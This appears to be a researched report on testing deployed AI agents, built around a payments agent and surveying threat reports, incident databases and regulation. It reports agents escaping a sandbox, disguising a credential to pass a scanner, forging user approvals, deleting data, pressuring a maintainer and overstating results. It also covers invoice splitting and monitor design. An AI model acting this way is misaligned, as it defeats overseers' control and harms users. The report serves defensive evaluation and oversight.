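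The same method could work on a payments agent. The dishonest employee could split his €18,400 invoice into four of €4,600, each below the €5,000 limit, so that none needed approval. A test that judged each payment separately would pass all four.

Anthropic's safeguards eventually detected the attack because it went on for long enough. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. By then some of the break-ins had succeeded.

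Outsiders can confirm very little of this, because Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security teams could look for. Its estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work is also hard to interpret. Anthropic treats the speed of the requests, several operations per second at the peak, as proof that the model worked autonomously. The speed proves that the attacks were automated, but part of that automation came from the attackers' own software, which tracked each attack and moved it from one phase to the next.

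In one of Anthropic's examples, a break-in took Claude one to four hours and its human operators two to ten minutes. In another, a database theft took Claude two to six hours and the operators five to twenty minutes. The operators therefore spent about 1% to 14% of the total time, while Anthropic puts their share of the "total effort" at 10% to 20%. Either the examples are not typical or "effort" means something other than time.

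Anthropic also reports that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. For instance, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check everything. This makes the campaign look less like the work of a tireless expert team, which Anthropic says such systems can now do.

### Later threat reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including cyber attacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. According to CyberScoop, the cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools to exploit software flaws.

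Anthropic's case studies can establish that some people with little skill now carry out serious attacks. They cannot support the broader conclusion, reported by CyberScoop, that AI has removed the advantage in skill that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. Anthropic, quoted by WDBO, says the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. To show that the advantage is gone, Anthropic would also need to count the unskilled people who tried and failed.

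A larger study avoids part of this problem. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had identified the accounts. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of the accounts used AI to build attack tools such as malware.

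That percentage covers only the accounts Anthropic caught. Suppose its safeguards catch half of the accounts that build attack tools but only a tenth of the other malicious ones, because a request for malware is easier to recognise than a request for a polite email. Accounts that build attack tools would then make up about 29% of all malicious accounts. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much better its safeguards detect one kind of misuse than another, and Anthropic can only estimate what it has missed.

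Anthropic's other main conclusion from the study is that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how they combine the model's work into a longer operation, rather than in technical skill. GTG-1002 fits this description. A red team for the payments agent should therefore include someone who can plan a fraud lasting several weeks, as well as people who are good at writing hostile emails.

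### A model that OpenAI took away from its own staff

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behavior, but the company had limited and monitored the model's use, so it noticed the problem and withdrew access.

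The two main examples come from evaluation tasks, so they are weaker evidence about everyday work than the rest of the account. In one, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the competition's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the new technique, and several later record-holders cited it.

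That case is close to a prompt injection, since the agent gave a text it had read priority over its operator's instruction. But nobody had written the text to mislead it. An honest supplier's invoice could have the same effect on a payments agent if it contained the line "please pay on receipt, no further approval needed".

In the other example, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the servers that ran an evaluation. When a scanner blocked it for handling a login credential, the model disguised the credential and told the user why. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time can allow every step of a sequence that no user would approve.

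OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the failures. It found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. To evaluate the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, without giving numbers, and that everything they missed was of low severity.

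Some of those misses look serious. The model tried, without a good reason, to log in to other OpenAI employees' computing resources, and failed. It also issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and only a timeout prevented this. OpenAI seems to have graded these events by the damage they did. If a company's agent tried to send €18,400 to the wrong account and only a dropped connection stopped the payment, the company would be unwise to record the event as minor.

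OpenAI restored limited access and states that it saw no serious circumvention of safeguards in the following weeks. It published this statement on 20 July, the day its investigators discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face nine days earlier. The attack happened during testing, so it does not contradict the statement, which is about internal use. But it is a reason to ask how much OpenAI's monitoring could have missed, since OpenAI can only report the incidents it detects.

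### Mistakes, permissions and forged approvals

Outside laboratories, agents have deleted data, moved money and caused outages. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such cases in *Scheming in the wild* for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. Four of them show how user error, excessive permissions and uninstructed action can combine.

| Case | What people did | Permission that made the harm possible | What the agent did | Most likely cause |
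|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased drive | A user told a coding agent to "clear the cache" | Deleting a whole drive without confirmation | Misread the instruction and erased years of photographs and client work | Accident |
| Cryptocurrency treasury | A stranger asked for a small sum | Sending about 5% of all the tokens in existence | Sent about $270,000, far more than the stranger had requested | Manipulation and an error in the amount |
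| Outage at Amazon's cloud business | Not public | Deleting a working environment | Chose to delete and rebuild the environment, causing a 13-hour outage | Unclear |
| Forged go-ahead | The user had not approved the release of a website | Publishing the site and deleting files | Wrote an approval in the user's name, acted on it and claimed the user had sent it | Uninstructed action |

Excessive permissions contributed to the harm in every case, so a deployer can prevent much of it without knowing why the agent acted as it did. A confirmation step would probably have saved the drive, and a limit on each transfer would have protected most of the treasury. The forged go-ahead is the hardest to prevent this way, because the system required an approval but accepted one the agent had written. This case closely resembles that of the payments agent that fills in its own approval field.

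The evidence for these classifications is uneven. The only evidence for the forged go-ahead is one user's post. To classify the Amazon outage, an investigator would need to know whether an engineer had approved the deletion or had given the agent more access than intended, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that the full details are not public. They also describe a case in which Claude Code deleted a production system that held two and a half years of students' work, but they do not say what the user had asked for or approved.

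In a better-documented case, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library with about 130 million downloads a month, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The maintainer described the episode publicly, and the agent's owner released its standing instructions, which did not call for such behaviour. The best explanation is therefore that the agent acted without being told to, although outsiders have only the owner's word that he gave no other instructions.

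### How researchers find and classify cases

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found their cases on the social network X. They searched for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with words for deception or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned about 3.4 million posts. A cheap AI model filtered out most of them, leaving 183,420.

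Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence that an AI system had acted against its user's intentions or concealed what it was doing. The researchers told the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and to penalise jokes, advertisements and likely fakes. The model gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. After merging duplicates and removing cases from experiments, the researchers were left with 698 incidents.

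The total depends heavily on the threshold, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. A threshold of 6 would have left 182, and a threshold of 7 only 30. The matplotlib case was the only one to score 8, and none scored 9.

The researchers checked the model's scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. This is good agreement, but the check is too small for a search in which fewer than one post in 200 qualifies. If the model wrongly passed 0.2% of the unsuitable posts, about 365 of the 895 would be false alarms. Even if all 52 posts had been unsuitable and the model had rejected every one, its error rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three.

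The project continues as the Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice the number in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. The observatory's "loss-of-control incidents" are usually much smaller than the catastrophes that safety frameworks describe with that term. In one, an Australian gym member's agent removed another person from a class waiting list to get its user a place.

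METR (the group that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon) keeps a much smaller and more selective list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR grades each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. The grades depend on how much oversight would have been needed to stop or detect the behaviour. Eighteen cases come from METR's own evaluations, two from companies that reported anonymously, and 24 from public documents. METR believes most of the public cases happened in real use.

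Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards. This probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes and is not evidence that its models behave worse than others. A Claude model placed each case within its grade, including seven that involved that same version of Claude. A second judge from another developer would therefore be a useful check.

Twenty-five of METR's cases involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent's steps could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that had erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list, and METR acknowledges that much more severe incidents may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

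Databases that draw heavily on news stories tend to show fewer incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, while the observatory recorded more than twice as many in July alone. Few journalists will write about a coding agent that deleted one user's files. Many cases can also become a single record when the press covers them together. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor that does not represent its official views, treats the observatory's entire July total as one event.

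### Why the counts give no failure rate

The number of cases in a collection is the product of three quantities:

cases found = N × r × s

Here N is the number of tasks that agents carry out, r is the share of tasks in which an agent misbehaves, and s is the share of those incidents that someone notices and publishes and that the researchers then find. A deployer wants to know r, but only the product N × r × s, which is the number of incidents the researchers find, is public.

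The 300 incidents in July are consistent with very different rates of misbehavior. If agents carried out a billion tasks that month and one incident in ten reached the collection, they misbehaved in about one task in 333,000. If they carried out 100 million tasks and one incident in 10,000 reached it, they misbehaved in 3% of tasks, a rate 10,000 times higher. The collection has no information that would help readers choose between these rates.

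The growth in these counts is nearly as hard to interpret. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so growing attention to the subject is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But if the number of agent tasks tripled and users became 1.6 times as likely to post convincing evidence, the count would rise almost fivefold even if agents behaved no differently. Several popular agent products were released during those months, including OpenClaw, the software behind many of the cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the trend.

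The third quantity, s, varies with who is using the agent. Most of the observatory's cases this year came from software developers, who watch their agents closely and often post about their work. An accounts department that discovers a forged approval will probably tell only its lawyers. So cases from finance, health care or government could be rare in the collections even if they were common in reality.

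What to count is also disputed. When an agent deletes files it should have kept, it may have set aside the user's instruction or misunderstood it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider this ambiguity perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in interpreting their data. They note that incompetence often explains the most harmful cases just as well.

A company that deploys an agent can learn more about it by checking its payments than by reading 1,600 posts on X. The company knows how many payments the agent has made, and it can compare a random sample of them with the approver's own records. If 1,000 randomly chosen payments contain no forged approval, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of payments with forged approvals in that period.

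### Whether the test incidents have a counterpart in use

When the UK's AISI disclosed its incident in August 2026, it wrote that there was "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". Shaffer Shane said in Eastern Eye that some people wrongly believe misaligned behaviour happens only in tests. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, and AISI had funded the observatory's prototype.

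The institute's statement is consistent with the published cases if "similar" means as serious as what AISI's agents did. In AISI's test, an agent spent days trying to plant malicious code in a stranger's project and invented people to vouch for it. The nearest counterpart from real use in the first five months of the observatory's data is the matplotlib case. That agent also put pressure on a maintainer who had rejected its code, but it used a hostile blog post rather than malware and invented supporters.

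The statement does not justify general reassurance. Agents in real use have ignored repeated commands to stop, found ways around blocked permissions and approved their own actions in a user's name. AISI also wrote that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour in its test was to occur elsewhere. A serious attack can go unnoticed, as the earliest of Anthropic's test incidents did for about three months.

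## What deployers are required and advised to test

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, does not require the company to test its payments agent before using it. The Act's testing duties fall on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who can follow a Code of Practice to meet them, and on providers of high-risk systems. The Act does not list paying suppliers' invoices as a high-risk use. The General Data Protection Regulation does require organisations to regularly test the measures that keep personal data secure, and a sole trader's invoice contains personal data. But a company could meet that duty without checking whether its agent forges approvals.

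Much of what officials have written about agents is advice, including, in the United States, the ten practices on control incidents from October 2026. Bank supervisors have issued two relevant documents, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and a framework for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks. Organisations in any industry can use the advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

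| Instrument | Whom it binds | Which risk it names | Testing it asks for | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Their developers | Both, through the Code of Practice | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Attacks, but not uninstructed action | Tests against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
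| AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployers | Neither by name | None before use; monitoring during use | The same |
| Ten US practices | Nobody | Uninstructed action | Red teaming of controls and monitors; checks before a restart | Published 16 October 2026 |
| Federal Reserve guidance | Nobody; written for large banks | Neither; leaves out agents | Validation before use, monitoring afterwards | Published 17 April 2026 |
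| OCC framework | Nobody; written for examiners | Both | Checks that controls work | Published 4 November 2026 |
| *Careful adoption* | Nobody | Both | Repeated assessment during a gradual roll-out | Published 1 May 2026 |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody | Both | Completion of tasks, compliance with policy, use of tools | Published January 2026 |

### What EU law requires of each party

The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on the scale of the EU market or society as a whole. It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic. Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, run and document adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties took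 effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaches in August 2026.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three mostly involve people who misuse a model. In the Code, loss of control means that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, so the four risks cover both malicious actors and agents that act on their own.

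Signatories' safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. A developer could meet these requirements without testing whether its model forges a payment approval, because one company losing €18,400 is not a systemic risk.

Providers of high-risk systems have to run tests that are closer to everyday use. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. High-risk uses include recruitment, marking exams and assessing a person's creditworthiness. Before selling or using such a system, the provider must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose and that the provider has defined in advance. The Act does not set an acceptable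 failure rate. Requiring providers to set one before testing is a good rule because it prevents them from picking a lenient one after seeing the results.

The provider must consider foreseeable misuse, and the system must resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour. The Act's examples of attacks include inputs designed to make a model err, a description that fits prompt injection. The high-risk rules also require providers to deal with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They do not mention agents that exceed their instructions, but after the incidents of 2026 a provider would struggle to argue that an agent working around a restriction was unforeseeable.

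The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, gave providers more time to prepare. It moved the duties for listed uses such as credit assessment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and suspend use. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. Public bodies, and companies that evaluate individuals for credit or for life and health insurance, must assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. They can do this on paper, and none of these duties requires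 a deployer to test the system before it goes live.

### When a deployer takes on a provider's duties

A company that builds its own agent on a rented model and uses it is both a provider and a deployer from the start. Being a provider makes little difference for the payments agent, because that system is not high-risk, but it makes a large difference for a bank that builds its own agent to assess loan applicants.

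A deployer that buys its system can later become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. The company in the example could easily do the last of these without changing any code. Suppose its payments agent handles invoices well, and the sales department asks it to decide which individual customers may pay in instalments. That is likely to count as assessing their creditworthiness, a high-risk use. If so, the company would have to define thresholds, test against them and show that the agent resists attack.

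A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its purpose. Changing a system's permissions can qualify, just as changing its code can. If a bank buys a system that drafts loan recommendations and then lets it reject applicants without review, the bank has probably made a substantial modification, unless the provider had planned for that change. Deployers seldom think of granting a permission as modifying a product, so some may become providers without realizing it.

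The original provider must then supply the information and technical access that the new provider needs, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A deployer should therefore look for such a clause before it extends an agent's work, because it may be unable to complete the required tests without the original provider's help.

Retraining a general-purpose model rarely has the same effect. According to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. If the company fine-tuned the model on its old invoices using 10^20 operations, it would use about 33,000 times less computing power than the threshold. Fine-tuning on that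 scale can still weaken a model's safeguards, so the legal threshold is a poor guide to when a deployer should retest.

### How far the ten American practices reach

The practices recommended by NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though deployers can use them too. The agencies recommend a structured risk assessment before any deployment, and the National Law Review notes that one assessment can cover several runs. Senior leaders should let the work start only if they are satisfied with the level of risk.

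Most of the testing concerns the controls around the agent. Operators should have people and AI systems attack these controls before relying on them. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies would use AI systems as attackers only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. This condition is sensible because agents escaped from tests of their hacking skills over the summer. Operators should also attack their own monitors and, as the National Law Review reports, assume that the outputs under review may contain exploits aimed at the monitor. They can place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches a place it should not.

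After an incident, operators should not restart the agent until they have shown that its monitors, logs, permission limits and shutdown mechanism all work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.

Deployers can do most of this without access to the model's weights. The company can check whether the payment system rejects an approval written with the agent's credentials, and whether someone can stop the agent during a batch of payments. The agencies tell operators to design controls that expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes, so a deployer doesn't first have to estimate how inclined its agent is to do so. A company that rents a model can't carry out some other practices, such as preserving the weights for investigators or preventing the developer's later training from reinforcing the behaviour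 that led to the incident.

The Mitiga co-founder who criticised the practices' definition in TechRadar also objects to the agencies' list of layers to monitor, which covers the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. He points out that the list omits the accounts, access tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. The company's payment system keeps its own record of which account did what, and an agent that cannot write to that record cannot falsify it. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop similarly warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several connected services, and wanted more attention to withdrawing credentials. A deployer's test of its emergency stop should therefore include every account the agent can use.

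He also argues that companies delete their logs too soon. By his account, Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the police in Philadelphia. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. An organisation that kept its logs for 90 days, which he calls typical, would have had at most 18 days left to save them in the first case and six in the second, and would already have deleted them in the third. The AI Act's six-month minimum would have been enough in all three cases, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

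The co-founder is right that the document offers little to a company that someone else's agent has attacked, but the practices may come to matter to deployers in court. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether an organisation designed and deployed its AI reasonably. A company that had never tried to defeat its own approval control would then have a weakness in its defence.

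### Bank supervisors and the validation of agents

US banks used to validate their models under SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. A footnote to the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank therefore cannot cite either document as the current standard for validating an agent.

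SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes deterministic rules but includes AI that is neither generative nor agentic. Suppose a bank uses a payments agent like the company's and a statistical model that scores every invoice for fraud. The guidance covers the scoring model, but not the €5,000 rule or the agent that reads the score and decides what to do. The bank could therefore validate the scoring model thoroughly without learning whether the agent ignores the score.

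Under the same footnote, banks should use their general risk management to decide what governance the excluded systems need. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell likewise concludes that the exclusion does not exempt these systems from controls. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe or unsound practices or a breach of the law.

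Its three-part method of validation is still useful for agents. A review of conceptual soundness examines the design, the assumptions and the evidence from development. Nobody can trace a language model's design to a theory of invoice approval, but the guidance accepts other evidence where theory is impractical, such as a comparison with other models. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what actually happened. For a payments agent, that could mean comparing recorded approvals with the approver's own records. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

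Validation should normally come before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model earlier, it should restrict the model's use or watch it more closely. Reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to force a change, a combination that the guidance calls "effective challenge". Banks should also consider how models depend on one another. For example, an agent and its monitor share weaknesses if both run on the same language model.

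The guidance was written for models that turn data into estimates, and it does not account for an adversary. Its outcomes analysis would work well for a credit score that becomes less accurate as the economy changes. But it has no test for a person who searches for the one email that the agent will obey, or for an agent that behaves better when observed, so a bank could follow all three parts of the guidance and still miss both problems.

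The agencies knew their guidance left a gap, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied it, announced a coming request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were already asking banks about "kill switches", outside suppliers and tools that access data beyond what they are authorised to use. By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), examiners were asking what stops an agent from exceeding its authority and whether the bank can audit the agent's decisions. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the Federal Reserve and the OCC did not confirm either.

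The OCC put questions of this kind in writing on 4 November. Its framework covers agents and mentions payments among the uses examiners may look at. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes 16 components, including limits on permissions, human approval of consequential decisions and records good enough to reconstruct what a system did. Banks should consider testing whether their controls work and whether they can suspend a system or reverse its harmful actions. One component is titled "Model Risk Management Extensions", so some of the thinking behind SR 26-2 may reach agents through the framework after all.

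The framework does not create new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) observes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, and that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. The firm also describes oversight that becomes stricter as the possible consequences grow. Still, the framework lists what examiners may ask, so a bank preparing for an examination would be unwise to ignore it.

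The FDIC is at an earlier stage. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the agency has asked how its examiners can tell unsafe adoption of a technology from a properly controlled experiment. For agents, the distinction probably depends on what the agent is permitted to do. A bank is experimenting if its agent drafts payments for a person to send, but once it lets the agent send them, it has adopted the technology, even if it still calls the project an experiment.

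### Advice to organisations in any industry

CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May. The guide is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents (A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, 2026). It covers threats to agents and weaknesses within them, as well as risks that arise from agents' own behaviour (NCSC-NZ, *Joint Guidance*).

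*US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the guidance's central advice on testing is to introduce agents in stages and keep assessing them against current threats. The company could begin by letting its agent pay only small sums to existing suppliers, then extend its authority in steps. The company would have to decide for itself how much evidence justifies each step. A thousand clean payments to existing suppliers would be weak evidence that the agent can safely pay a new one, because most of the danger comes from the new account.

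AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, a commentary on a small technology site, quotes the guide as putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until evaluation methods mature. Reversibility is useful to test because the test doesn't require predicting what the agent will do. A company can send money to an account it owns and see whether it can get the payment back. If it can't, the company could hold every payment to a new account for a day.

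Singapore's framework covers the agent's own conduct more fully. It recommends testing whether an agent completes its tasks, complies with policy and uses its tools correctly. It also recommends testing agents both individually and as parts of a larger system, on varied data. Testing policy compliance separately from task completion is valuable because an agent that forges an approval to pay a genuine invoice has completed its task but broken policy, and a single score for "invoices paid correctly" could hide the failure. The framework also asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before they deploy it, and to decide when a person must approve an action.

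### What carries over from a developer's tests

A deployer can use a developer's test results for the model's own abilities and tendencies, as long as it deploys the same version with the same safeguards and settings. It would be wasteful for every customer to repeat a month of testing for biological misuse.

But the developer's tests did not include the company's mailbox, its suppliers, its staff or the approval field. These can matter as much as the choice of model. In OpenAI's workplace tests, a written policy on approvals was enough to prevent most of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions. The deployer writes that policy, so it cannot rely on a published rate to predict how often its own agent will go wrong.

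A developer's bad test results carry over to a customer's deployment more reliably than its good ones. If a developer finds that its model works around access restrictions, a customer should assume that the model can do so in its accounts office too. But if the model never did so in the developer's tests, the customer still can't put a limit on how often it will happen in that office, where the restrictions and the incentives to get around them are different. A failure that occurred with safeguards switched off may not carry over, since the customer's version may prevent it. Under SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve similarly expects a bank to understand how a purchased model works and to check its performance on the bank's own outcomes, even if the supplier keeps its code and data secret.

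The weight a developer's results deserve also depends on what outsiders could examine. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things an evaluator may receive: access to the model, information about it, and time. They describe three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs, and they receive minimal information. The middle level gives them partial access to the model's workings and substantial information, and the highest gives them full access and comprehensive information. More access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also creates security risks for the developer.

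A company that rents a model has the lowest level of access, or close to it, but it can test for as long as it likes. Paid evaluators sometimes have little time. Apollo Research, for example, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. A deployer reading that outsiders "evaluated" a model should therefore ask what access they had, how long they had it, and whether the developer could change or delay what they published.

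Developers' safety frameworks are weaker evidence than test results. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework combining the best practices from all 12 would have reached only 52%. Most of the companies had not quantified the risk they would accept or set a capability level at which they would pause development. The scores are from late 2025 and measure developers' written commitments, which can differ from the quality of their testing. They are still a good reason not to treat having a framework as evidence that a model is safe to connect to a bank account.

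Contracts can fill some of the gaps. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities. The most useful term for a deployer may be advance notice of a new model version, because an unannounced update leaves the deployer relying on outdated test results without knowing it.

### Who should carry the burden

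One reason to place the burden on developers is that only they can retrain the model and, unless they give others access, only they can examine all of its reasoning and internal activity. They can also run far more tests than any one customer. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model, and each attacks its own agent 300 times without success. By the rule of three, each can conclude only that the success rate is probably below 1%. If the developer made all 300,000 attempts and none succeeded, it could conclude that the rate is probably below 0.001%. When a test finds a weakness, the developer can try to repair it for all 1,000 companies at once, while a customer can only work around it. Many customers are also too small to employ anyone who could write a serious attack.

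However, the lower limit would apply only to the set-up that the developer tested. If 999 of the companies keep the approval field out of the agent's reach and one leaves it open, even 300,000 clean results with the field closed provide almost no evidence about the company that left it open. That company can find the open field in an afternoon and close it the same day, but the developer does not know that the field exists.

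For the payments agent, the argument for the deployer is stronger. The harm depends on a few permissions that the company grants and can withdraw without understanding the model. The company also loses the €18,400 if it gets them wrong, so it has a reason to check them. The argument weakens as an agent's job broadens. Nobody can list all the harmful actions open to a general assistant that has a browser, a mailbox and permission to run code, so its user has to depend much more on how the developer trained it. Resistance to hostile emails is also largely the developer's responsibility, since a customer cannot retrain the model to ignore them.

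Many companies will buy an accounts agent from a software supplier that rents the underlying model. The supplier chooses the default permissions and sees the same mistakes at many customers, so it is well placed to test the model and permissions together. The supplier is a provider under the AI Act, but as long as paying invoices is not a high-risk use, it has no more duty to run these tests than its customers do.

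## A worked validation plan for one agent

A British retailer wants an agent to read customers' messages and pay refunds. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says the retailer is responsible if the agent breaks the law. Downes's *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, written for the consumer group Which?, explains that this is true even if another company built the agent. The law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes that the guidance is not binding, but that the CMA expects proper testing and continued monitoring. To meet that expectation, the retailer needs a plan with numbers.

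The retailer is invented, and all its figures are illustrative. It receives 200,000 refund requests a month, or about 6,700 a day. The agent can look up orders, reply to customers, pay refunds and pass a case to staff. It may pay refunds of up to £50 by itself, and a person must approve anything larger. A refund is wrongful if the retailer's policy does not allow it, and the retailer wants fewer than 20 wrongful refunds a month from ordinary requests.

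### Rules and threats

The plan starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden actions. The agent may refund an order once, up to the price paid, to the card that paid for it. It must not pay any other account, split a refund to stay under £50, write or change an approval, or reveal one customer's details to another. The list also states which cases the agent handles, such as card purchases from the last 90 days. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026), a survey, describes how engineers of automated vehicles similarly define the conditions in which a vehicle may operate and require a safe fallback when it leaves them. The refund agent's fallback is to pass the case to staff.

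The payment system should enforce these rules wherever possible. TechTarget's *AI agent security* quotes a security director as saying, "Instruction is not containment." Rules can also conflict. For example, the retailer may owe a refund on a faulty gift but be unable to discuss the order without revealing who bought it. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* quotes a software executive who advises companies to state which rule takes priority.

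Scale AI, which tests other companies' agents, begins by listing about 15 categories of harm, with safe, bad and borderline examples of each. The borderline examples are the most useful to the retailer. Suppose a customer returns shoes a day late because she was in hospital. If two experienced employees would decide her case differently, the retailer needs a clearer rule before it can mark the agent's decision right or wrong.

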